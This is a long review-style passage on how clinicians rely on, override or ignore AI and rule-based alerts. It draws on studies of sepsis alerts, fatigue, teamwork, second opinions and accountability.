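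Accounts of a single hospital's results can also differ. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) studied a large teaching hospital. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that staff there overrode nearly three quarters of the alerts and that 40% of the overrides were inappropriate. Poly and colleagues list an override rate of 46.2% for what appears to be the same study, so the ends of their range are best treated as approximate.

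The records also don't show partial reliance. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert was that they would monitor the patient. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and then orders the blood tests that the warning recommends has followed part of the advice, but the computer records an override. Some overrides do harm, though. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

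Many alerts are not worth acting on. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 drug alerts from 2019 and 2020 and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher among all alerts.

Comparable override rates for machine-learning alerts are hard to find, but some of these systems have the same problem with false alarms. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, cites an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns staff of possible sepsis. The evaluation found that only 12% of the system's alerts were correct and that it caught a third of sepsis cases. If a nurse received 100 such alerts and dismissed only the 88 false ones, her override rate would be 88% and she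 would have made no mistakes. If she also dismissed six real ones, her override rate would rise only to 94%, but she would have missed half of the patients the system had correctly flagged.

Clinicians' own reports are also hard to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, another review, describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians assessed 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system. 30% of the nurses and 9% of the others said an alert had changed what they did. But a correct alert may change nothing if the team has already started treatment. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely gave them new information.

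Patients may be more likely to die when clinicians ignore a good alert. The intensive care review also describes a study of TREWS, a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis, which covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Workload may explain part of this difference, because staff may be slowest to answer alerts when a ward is very busy, and patients there may do worse for other reasons, such as delays in getting antibiotics.

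### Alerts before and after a diagnosis

*The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making* (Born, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 83 studies of software in emergency care, including alerts, guidelines and access to patient records. It grouped the systems by whether the information arrived before or after the doctor had a working diagnosis, and by whether it appeared automatically or the doctor had to open it. The table gives the share of measured outcomes, such as following a guideline or the length of a patient's stay, that changed as the designers intended.

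| | Appeared automatically | Doctor had to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Before a working diagnosis | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| After a working diagnosis | 35 of 40 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Born and colleagues suggest that information overload explains the pattern. A doctor meeting a patient for the first time already has more information than she can handle, so an alert adds to the overload. If she is unsure what is wrong, though, she will look something up. Once she has a diagnosis, she has less to think about and can pay attention to a warning about the scan or drug she has just ordered, but she rarely feels the need to open a guideline. Most of the few early alerts that worked required only one action, such as ordering a lactate test, while many of those that failed required several.

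Overload is a plausible explanation, but the review did not measure it. Doctors may have responded better to the late alerts because those alerts were better. Most of the early alerts were meant to detect conditions such as sepsis from incomplete records, which produces many false alarms. The late ones mostly applied simple rules to an order the doctor had just placed, so they were more likely to be right and arrived while the doctor could still change the order. The numbers for information that doctors had to open are also very small, and the review gave strong and weak studies equal weight.

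### Tired, stressed and interrupted clinicians

Fatigue is hard to measure, because hours worked are a poor guide to how tired someone is. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, tried to detect it from what doctors wrote. Using notes from 129,228 visits to one American emergency department between 2010 and 2012, they trained a statistical model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. Given one note of each kind, the model would correctly tell which was which only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But its fatigue scores were also higher on night shifts and after a doctor had seen many patients, though it had not been trained to predict either.

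The researchers then looked at 1,017 patients whom doctors had tested for a heart attack. A low share of positive results suggests that doctors are testing the wrong patients. The number of days a doctor had worked made no difference to this share. The share fell by 17.9% for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

It is also unclear how much of the score reflects fatigue. The model gave higher scores to notes about Black and Hispanic patients, although these patients were no more likely to see a doctor who had worked many days. It also gave higher scores to notes written by a language model, which does not get tired. One of the main features it used was how predictable the wording was. Even a well-rested doctor may write a predictable note and order a speculative test if she learns little from the patient.

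The study involved no AI advice, so we can only infer what it means for reliance on AI. If doctors do judge less well when tired, relying more on AI could be sensible, as it may have been for the hurried pathologists. But tired doctors may also be less able to spot the AI's mistakes.

Acute stress seems to affect some parts of clinical work more than others. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American ambulance clinicians, summarises an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance and communication got worse and they remembered less about the case. Several of Hou's interviewees described something similar, which they called "falling to the level of training".

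The paramedics LeBlanc studied had no AI advice either. If the pattern carries over to AI advice, a stressed crew would still respond to an alert when the response is a drilled step, such as calling the hospital. They would be worse at weighing the alert against the patient's other signs or explaining to a colleague why they disagreed with it. Stress could therefore make the crew more likely to over-rely on a system whose advice they have practised following, and to under-rely on an unfamiliar one.

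Interruptions are a particular problem for automated advice because alerts are themselves interruptions. Ancker and colleagues note that frequent false alarms can make people perform worse on the task they were doing and respond less to the next alarm. The simulated prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues comes closest to testing how interruptions affect reliance. Medical students handled some cases with interruptions and others without, and the interruptions had no measurable effect on automation bias. But interruptions may be more disruptive on a ward, where clinicians have other patients to worry about, than they were in the simulation.

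### Do overloaded clinicians do whatever is easiest?

Overloaded clinicians, like those facing a deadline, may take whichever action requires the least effort. They would then accept advice that the software has already filled in and ignore advice that they have to open, read or act on, which would explain much of this evidence. The same doctor could over-rely on one system and under-rely on another within an hour, depending on how many clicks each one needs. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied both workload and the effort needed to accept the advice.

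Some of the evidence fits the idea that people choose easier options when they are busy. In the flight simulation, leaving the gauges to the computer was the easiest option, and people missed faults when they had other tasks to do. Dismissing a drug warning is usually quicker than choosing another drug. *One at a Time?* (Hathaway, Kagan and Jones, 2026) cites research showing that emergency physicians choose easier cases when their workload is high. Small changes in effort can also alter what doctors order. In one study that Born and colleagues reviewed, emergency department staff ordered fewer urine cultures after the department left only one test in the "frequently ordered" section of its ordering screen.

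Other findings do not fit the idea that doctors only want to save effort. Before they had a diagnosis, the emergency doctors in Born's review seem to have made good use of information they had to look for, while alerts that required no searching mostly failed. If doctors only wanted to save effort, we would expect the opposite. In the academic emergency department with the 63.8% override rate, doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. The sickest patients presumably need the most work, so doctors trying only to save effort should have overridden more of the alerts for these patients. Those alerts may have been more relevant, but that would also suggest that doctors were paying attention to what the alerts contained.

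Hathaway and colleagues also found that clinicians do not always avoid work. In an experiment with 73 emergency physicians, 73% claimed several waiting patients at once even when it reduced their own pay. These physicians often said they wanted to stay busy. Claiming several patients at once can leave patients waiting longer.

A better explanation may be that clinicians weigh the effort of checking advice against how useful they expect it to be. Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to check a sepsis alert, and 12% of the alerts are right. The nurse then spends about 83 minutes checking alerts for every one that is right. If half were right, it would be 20 minutes. On a busy night, that leaves less time for other patients, so an alert that would be worth checking in the morning may not be worth checking then. If this explanation is right, a heavier workload should make clinicians ignore poor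 alerts more than good ones, provided they can tell them apart. But they will often judge an alert by earlier ones, and dismiss a correct warning because the system is usually wrong.

This account also explains why doctors consult a guideline when they are unsure of a diagnosis but not once they have one. Like the least-effort account, it predicts that busy clinicians will accept more pre-filled advice, whether it is right or wrong. There is especially little evidence for this prediction, because the hospital studies of overrides examined warnings that clinicians could dismiss, not doses that the software had already filled in.

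## How does working in a team change reliance on AI?

The person who sees AI advice often lacks the authority to act on it. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient and phone the doctor, but she usually cannot prescribe the antibiotics. The doctor may hear about the alert only from the nurse, along with her opinion of it. Following the advice then takes at least two decisions by two people, and either person can stop good advice or let bad advice through.

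Teams can leave good AI advice unused because nobody is sure whose job it is to act on it. Most of the evidence for this comes from field studies of how staff divide the work, which measure reliance only indirectly. The common hope that a second person will catch the AI's mistakes has less support.

### Advice for people who cannot act on it

Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave its emergency staff a machine-learning tool that predicted which patients would need to stay in hospital. *From prediction to practice* (Raven, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) covers the tool's first four months. A web dashboard showed each patient's probability of admission soon after arrival and updated it every five minutes. The dashboard did not recommend any action because the clinicians did not want extra decision rules at that stage.

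The predictions stayed accurate, but staff made little use of them. Of the 25 who answered a survey, about half said they rarely used the tool and 17% said they never did. Nurses could see the value of knowing early that a patient would need a bed, but they had no authority to admit anyone. Physicians could, but they often waited for test results, a specialist's agreement or a supervisor's opinion before deciding. A high probability of admission did not lead anyone to reserve a bed.

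Besides the problem of authority, staff had to open the dashboard separately from the patient record, and shortages of space elsewhere in the hospital delayed admissions regardless of what the tool predicted. A survey of 25 people cannot show how much each obstacle mattered. But a hospital that looked only at how rarely nurses acted on the predictions might have concluded that they distrusted the software, when they had no way to act on them.

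Sepsis alerts also often depend on two people. In SCREEN, a trial of rule-based alerts in five hospitals, alerts appeared in the patient's record and on a device carried by the nurse in charge of the ward. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert prompted the nurse to notify the physician and the physician to assess the patient. If the nurse did not call, the patient's treatment could depend on whether the physician happened to open the record.

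Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025), in *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the sepsis treatment process.

It is hard to tell how much a nurse's response to an alert affects how promptly physicians treat the patient. Nurses are more likely to respond when the patient looks ill, and physicians are more likely to treat such a patient promptly whatever the nurse does. A simple comparison of answered and unanswered alerts would therefore exaggerate the nurse's influence. One solution is an instrumental variable, something that changes how nurses respond but affects physicians in no other way. These are rare on a ward. The number of patients a nurse is looking after, for example, is unsuitable because a full ward slows physicians down too.

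Random assignment avoids part of this problem. SEPTIC is a pair of trials, one with 12,284 inpatients and the other with 25,668 emergency patients. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for inpatients* and Veeva's listing for emergency department patients describe a design that randomly assigns whether an alert about a patient goes to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. Comparing how soon treatment starts in the four groups can show whether alerting both people adds anything to alerting one. It can't show what happens when a nurse takes the alert seriously, because the trials vary only who receives it. The alerts also use a simple rule, the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which include temperature and heart rate, and staff might treat a machine-learning score differently.

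Some hospitals deliberately send the alert to the person with less authority. Wardi, who works on an AI tool that monitors more than 150 variables for signs of sepsis, told the journalist Dorothy Brooks that his team chose to alert emergency nurses because they often have the most contact with patients. That makes sense if the main difficulty is judging whether the alert is right, but it adds a step if the difficulty is getting treatment ordered. Designers can also plan for staff who do not respond, as Ayvaci and colleagues did in *To Catch a Killer* by developing a system that takes caregivers' compliance into account in determining whether to send an alert.

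Another approach is to have the nurse and physician meet as soon as the alert appears. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues in which a high deterioration risk score triggered this short meeting, called a huddle. The researchers compared patients just above the score's threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise have been similar. Escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert and huddle. This looks like a benefit if staff were preventing deterioration and not just responding to it less.

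The comparison cannot separate the effect of the meeting from that of the alert, because patients above the threshold got both. In another study from the same review, Scott and colleagues made alerts for septic shock visible to staff and found almost no change in early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). The two studies concerned different conditions and outcomes, so they only weakly suggest that the meeting matters more than the alert.

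### The telephone calls behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had a separate group of nurses pass on the AI's advice to physicians. Its system, Sepsis Watch, uses deep learning, a kind of machine learning based on large neural networks, to estimate emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe its introduction in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Nurses from the rapid response team, which normally goes to patients who are deteriorating elsewhere in the hospital, watched the risk scores and telephoned the responsible emergency physician when a patient's risk was high. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse then tracked whether treatment was on schedule.

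The calls were awkward for the nurses because a nurse from another team, who had usually not seen the patient, was raising a possible diagnosis with a physician who had. According to *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's (2020) study of the system, the nurses read the patient's record before calling so that they could answer questions. They thought about when to call a busy department and how to word the message so that it did not sound like an instruction. The physician still made the diagnosis and decided on treatment.

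Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the nurses were fixing the disruption that the new system caused. It probably affected reliance in two ways. A nurse who has read the record can give the physician reasons that the score alone does not, which makes a correct warning harder to dismiss. She can also notice when a high score has an obvious harmless explanation. Neither study compared the calls with alerts sent straight to physicians, so the size of these effects is unknown. But the nurses were part of the system, so physicians at a hospital that installed only the software might well respond differently.

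### Waiting for a colleague

A team can fail to follow advice that all its members accept. Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care*, studied this in three American intensive care units that were supposed to use Wake Up and Breathe, a protocol that helps staff decide when a patient can come off a ventilator. In clinical trials, the protocol shortened patients' time on the ventilator and reduced deaths. The researchers observed staff for more than 40 hours, interviewed 17 of them and held four design workshops.

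The protocol needs three people. A nurse first stops the sedation to see whether the patient can tolerate being awake. A respiratory therapist, who manages the ventilator, then turns off its support to see whether the patient can breathe without help. Finally, the nurse, therapist and physician decide together whether to remove the breathing tube.

If the nurse stops the sedation long before the therapist arrives, the patient may lie awake and distressed with a tube in the throat. If too much sedative remains by then, the patient may fail the breathing test for that reason alone. The team needs to finish both tests before the morning round, when it makes its decisions. Otherwise, the patient often stays on the ventilator until the next day.

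Yildirim and colleagues found that disagreement with guidelines was not a substantial barrier here, although earlier research had listed it as a common reason for not following them. Staff were unsure which patients were eligible, when the therapist would come, whether the physician wanted the tests done and even which drugs counted as sedatives. They turned to tasks they were more certain about and missed the window for the protocol. The researchers describe this as a kind of procrastination that staff were not aware of. They based this interpretation on what they saw and heard in a single health system, but it fits the practical problem that a nurse has good reason not to wake a patient for a therapist who may be an hour away.

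The protocol is a general rule and involves no AI, so it is only indirectly relevant to AI advice. If a hospital added software that correctly identified eligible patients for the nurse, she would still not know when the therapist was coming or whether the physician wanted to go ahead. In the computer's records, her delay would look like under-reliance on the software. Letting the nurse and the therapist see when the other was free might help more than making the prediction more accurate.

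### Does a second person catch the AI's mistakes?

If two clinicians each miss 30% of an AI system's errors, and do so independently, both will miss the same error only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But they are likely to miss the same errors, and the second may check less carefully because she knows the first has already agreed with the AI. If she misses 80% of the errors that her colleague missed, 24% of all errors get past them both (0.3 × 0.8), which is not much better than the 30% that get past one clinician working alone.

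The best-known test of whether a second person reduces automation errors comes from aviation. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews made omission and commission errors as often as individuals did. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, whether they worked alone or in pairs.

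This result applies best to two clinicians who look at the same screen together, such as two junior doctors reading the same scan with the same AI markings. A nurse and a doctor on a ward have different information, so their errors should be more independent than those of a crew watching the same instruments. For example, the nurse may have seen the patient become confused over the past hour, while the doctor may know about an earlier infection. But this advantage disappears if the doctor hears only "the computer says sepsis" over the telephone and agrees.

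*Detecting sepsis*, a study in which nurses and doctors or other prescribers judged the same patients, gives some evidence that the two roles notice different things. About a third of sepsis screens met the SIRS criteria, and in almost two thirds of those neither the nurse nor the prescriber thought infection was the cause. Nurses suspected infection more often than prescribers did, and earlier in patients who were later transferred to intensive care. The researchers suggest this is because nurses spend more time at the bedside and notice subtle changes before they appear in the measurements. Nurses may also just suspect infection more readily, which would lead them to recognize it earlier but also to raise more false alarms. The study did not test whether nurses or prescribers could correct an AI system.

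Discussing AI advice in a group may increase reliance on it. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave lay people advice from an AI model and asked them to predict, alone or in groups, whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When a group overturned a wrong recommendation, its members were more confident in their decision than individuals who did the same.

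Unlike such a group, a medical team has members who are trained for the task, know each other and have different ranks. The closest equivalent in a hospital is probably a multidisciplinary meeting, where several specialists discuss one case. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (Cooper, Haroon and colleagues, 2025), a British nurse practitioner described an AI tool as the replacement for a human member of such a meeting. If clinicians come to see the software as another colleague, its agreement could make a shared mistake look like a consensus. Chiang and colleagues' result is a reason to test this in real meetings, but not strong evidence that it happens there.

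### Asking a senior doctor

Doctors who are unsure about AI advice can ask someone more experienced. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes an experiment that gave doctors this option in a mock intensive care unit. The 38 participants were intensive care physicians, and about half had less than five years' experience. Each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a chart and a monitor, while a member of the research team played the bedside nurse.

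For each patient, the physician prescribed a dose of fluids and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their prescription. They also said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves, and whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

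The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system, and made two of them unsafe by suggesting far too much or far too little of a treatment. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor dramatically in a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

The published paper reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones. A breakdown in an earlier version suggests that the 92% combines two responses. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations outright. The other nine percentage points came from physicians who would have let the recommendation go ahead but had asked for a senior opinion, and the researchers assumed that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected it.

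This assumption is generous. Physicians failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and asked for help in about seven of those 13 cases. But they had asked for help in 40% of all cases before they saw any AI advice. At that rate, we would expect about five requests among the 13 even if none of these physicians had noticed anything wrong. No senior doctor took part, so nobody knows how many of the errors one would have caught. The safer estimate of how often physicians working alone would have blocked the unsafe advice is 83%.

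Unsafe recommendations made physicians more likely to ask for help, which they did in 57% of cases, compared with 36% after safe recommendations. Junior physicians asked much more often than senior ones (65% against 25%). Junior physicians stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations themselves, not significantly fewer than senior physicians did. When the researchers also counted requests for help as stopping a recommendation, the two groups were almost level, at 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors.

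By this measure, a junior's safety therefore depends partly on a senior answering the call. On a night shift, the senior may be busy or asleep at home. A junior who delays calling may also make the senior's job harder. In one scenario, the unsafe recommendation noticeably shifted the vasopressor doses physicians chose, but no shift was apparent among those who had not asked for help. The physicians most swayed by the advice seem to have been among those who wanted a second opinion. If they then told a senior their revised dose without mentioning the AI, the senior would hear a plan the AI had already influenced.

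The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, which suggests that they noticed a problem. They did not look significantly more at the patient's chart, the monitor or the AI's explanation. Many could presumably tell that a dose was extreme without checking anything, but they might have needed to check those sources to notice a smaller dosing error.

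The experiment also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation but were persuaded to accept it. With so few participants, the true proportion who would give in could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 18%. No physician switched from accepting the unsafe recommendation to stopping it, although only a handful could have.

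Nurses may have more influence on treatment than this experiment suggests. The nurse was an actor following a script, and the physicians had not worked with her before. Participants also said that in real intensive care they usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose within a reasonable range. The nurse would then often be the first to see the AI's recommended dose, and what she could do about a bad one would depend partly on whether the hospital's rules let her override it.

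The high rejection rate may not carry over to ordinary practice either. The physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients, and the unsafe doses were extreme enough for most clinicians to consider them inappropriate. Physicians given identical information also prescribed very different doses, so some of the 29% who rejected "safe" advice may have had a reasonable alternative in mind.

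### What colleagues think of people who use AI

Clinicians also care what their colleagues think of them. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, gave 276 clinicians a description of a fictional physician. Those told that the physician relied mainly on generative AI rated the physician's clinical skill lower than those told that the physician did not use it. The difference was smaller when the physician used AI only to verify a decision. The clinicians were rating a stranger they had only read about, and a real colleague's reputation would depend on much else.

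Some of the 20 British health professionals whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed held similar views. The researchers asked them to imagine using an AI tool to choose a treatment for a patient with several long-term conditions. A trainee general practitioner (GP) said it would "lead to lazy clinical practice" and that she would rather check the answer herself. An experienced GP would assume the tool had passed the proper checks, and thought checking its answers again would defeat its purpose. If he were supervising her, each might regard the other's way of working as a fault.

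These attitudes could change reliance in either direction. A doctor who fears looking lazy may reject good advice, or may follow it without telling colleagues. Following it silently is worse for a team that depends on senior doctors to catch errors, because a consultant who doesn't know that a diagnosis came from software has no reason to ask whether the software was right. As more colleagues use a tool, the pressure may reverse, and a doctor who disagrees with it may have to explain why. Half of Cooper's interviewees expected a gradual, flexible introduction to work best, which would give these norms time to form. Most of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so their answers are better evidence of what they currently consider good practice than of what they would do once everyone around them was using it.

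## Does having to justify a decision make clinicians check AI advice more carefully?

Expecting to justify a decision can make people check automated advice more carefully. It can also make them do what their superiors seem to want, or defend what they have already done. The effect depends on when they learn that they will have to justify themselves, whether they know the views of the person who will question them, and whether they must justify their method or the result. These findings come from experiments with students, pilots and online workers. Clinicians interviewed in Jordan said that unclear responsibility made them less willing to rely on AI, but interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour.

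### When people think harder and when they conform

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how different kinds of accountability change people's judgements. The nurse with the sepsis alert is under process accountability if she has to explain how she reached her decision, including whether she examined the patient, and under outcome accountability if her manager judges her by whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. Accountability also varies by whether she learns before or after deciding that she will have to explain herself, and by whether she knows what her questioner thinks, for example that the manager wants every alert passed on to a doctor.

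Tetlock's explanation assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If the nurse knows the manager's view and has not yet made up her mind, the easiest course is to adopt it, so she calls the doctor without looking closely at the patient. If she doesn't know the manager's view, she has to anticipate objections. Someone might ask whether she looked at the latest blood results, or whether the surgery could explain the raised pulse, and she needs to check before she can answer. If she has already closed the alert when she learns that someone will ask about it, changing her mind would look like admitting a mistake, so she is likely to put her effort into justifying her decision.

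Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions by asking 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, such as capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion and half afterwards. The results supported all three predictions. People moved towards the views of an audience they knew about, weighed more considerations when they did not know the audience's views, and defended themselves once they had committed to an opinion.

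The researchers measured how many considerations people recognised and how well they connected them, not whether they reached the right answer. Unlike a question about capital punishment, a sepsis alert can be checked against a correct answer, and a nurse could think of good arguments on both sides and still choose wrongly.

In an experiment on a murder trial, people who expected to justify their verdict relied less on their first impression of the evidence. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, this worked only if people knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to do so. If the same is true of AI advice, telling a clinician about an audit after she has read a case would not change how she read it, although it might affect how she reads the next one.

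In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said the kind that helps is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" that people respect. This means they know before deciding that they will have to justify the decision to people whose views they don't know. Clinicians seldom work under these conditions. A junior doctor usually knows what her consultant thinks of the software, and staff know which alerts the hospital has told them to act on.

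### Answering for the method or for the result

Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability, in which people answer for how they made a decision rather than for its result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and estimate probabilities more accurately. This may be because it is less stressful. A nurse who answers only for results can be blamed when a patient deteriorates even if she did everything right, whereas a nurse who answers for her method knows she is safe as long as she can defend it.

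Outcome accountability could also make people abandon a useful algorithm. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which participants received a simple rule for making predictions. Those who had to answer for the accuracy of their judgements used the rule less and tried to find something better. If the rule predicts better than the person, dropping it is under-reliance. A doctor whose hospital judges her by her patients' outcomes might likewise look for exceptions to a good risk score.

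The advantage of process accountability may not carry over to hospitals, though, because hospitals usually tell their staff what counts as a good process. Patil and colleagues point out that most experimenters did not, so participants had to find a process they could defend to anybody. Suppose a protocol requires a nurse to phone the doctor within 15 minutes of every sepsis alert, and her manager checks whether she did. She is answering for her process, but she also knows what the manager wants. Her safest choice is to phone, whether or not the alert is right. Process accountability would then increase her reliance on the software without making her check its alerts.

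Outside the laboratory, people may also favour information that suits those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise socially acceptable information over the most accurate. In two other experiments, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) asked people to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. This made people less confident but no more accurate, and did not change how they reached their judgements. The researchers note that this form of accountability may have been too weak to have an effect.

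### Accountability and automation errors in the cockpit

Aviation psychologists have tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka shows how large the bias was without accountability. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half had a computer aid that told them when something needed a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to mention, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

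Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Almost a quarter followed all six. Overall, students with the aid still did better than those without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events rather than 84. A good remedy would reduce these errors without losing that benefit.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias among students in a simulated flight task. Students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both are closer to outcome than to process accountability, so the result does not fit the usual preference for process accountability. The task may explain this, because students who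 wanted to be accurate only had to look at the gauges, whereas a nurse who wants to be accurate about sepsis has to examine the patient and interpret results that may conflict.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, according to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract covering experiments with both students and commercial pilots.

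The link between feeling accountable and checking instruments is much weaker evidence that accountability works, because careful pilots may do more of both. If so, making a careless pilot more accountable would not help. Pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. Clinicians are already accountable too, so they resemble the pilots more than the students, though a hospital can change what its staff answer for and to whom.

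*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a later experiment, tested 52 undergraduates on identifying targets in a simulated combat task. They made more errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, but the difference disappeared among accountable participants. Accountability may therefore help most when the aid is poor, because there are more mistakes to catch.

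In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins questions whether the older findings apply to current technology. One reason they might not is that checking can now take much longer. A student could check the flight aid by glancing at a gauge, while the nurse needs about ten minutes to check a sepsis alert. Accountability can motivate her to check, but it doesn't free up the ten minutes she needs.

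### Raising the stakes with money

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how pressure affects people's use of AI advice. They paid 302 online workers in the United States to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get this right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their mind. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

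Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. Under the baseline rule, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Under the second, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Under the third, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw the AI's answers without explanations. Another saw the words in the review that had most influenced the AI, and another read a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

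When people risked losing money for mistakes, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice than at baseline, but their accuracy hardly changed. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 6% less often without explanations and 8% less often with ChatGPT's explanations. People who are almost guessing may find someone else's answer more attractive when a mistake costs them money.

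Explanations changed the effect of the penalty. With highlighted words, participants facing a penalty accepted correct advice more often than at baseline and resisted wrong advice about as well. ChatGPT's explanations improved the use of advice at baseline, but pressure cancelled out this benefit. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever answer the AI gave, so wrong answers came with explanations too. This could be a particular problem for a clinician who expects questions, because she could repeat the software's explanation as her own justification without checking anything. The experiment did not test this.

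Under the time limit, participants who saw explanations became worse both at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. The drop was statistically significant only with ChatGPT's explanations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Hurrying may have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, which would fit these results better than the researchers' conclusion that rushed participants relied more on the AI. One participant did report relying on it more, but people who simply followed the AI more would have accepted more of its right answers.

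The individual scores were also noisy, because each participant saw only four wrong AI answers under each payment rule and would have started out right in about two of those cases. More importantly, participants didn't have to explain their decisions to anyone. The penalty raised the cost of being wrong, which is one part of accountability, but participants had no critic whose objections they had to anticipate. The study also couldn't show whether pressure makes people check more when checking would help, because participants had only the review to go on, whereas a clinician can examine the patient again.

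None of these experiments shows how accountability changes clinicians' reliance on AI. The experiments with pathologists, trauma clinicians and intensive care physicians used real clinical tasks but did not vary whether participants would have to justify their decisions.

### What clinicians say they would do

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions. Participants did not know who would be responsible if AI advice contributed to harming a patient, and nearly all agreed that the lack of clear rules made clinicians less willing to rely on AI. A psychiatrist said this lack of rules made every decision involving AI feel "like standing on sand". Many said they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional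 practice, whatever the AI recommended.

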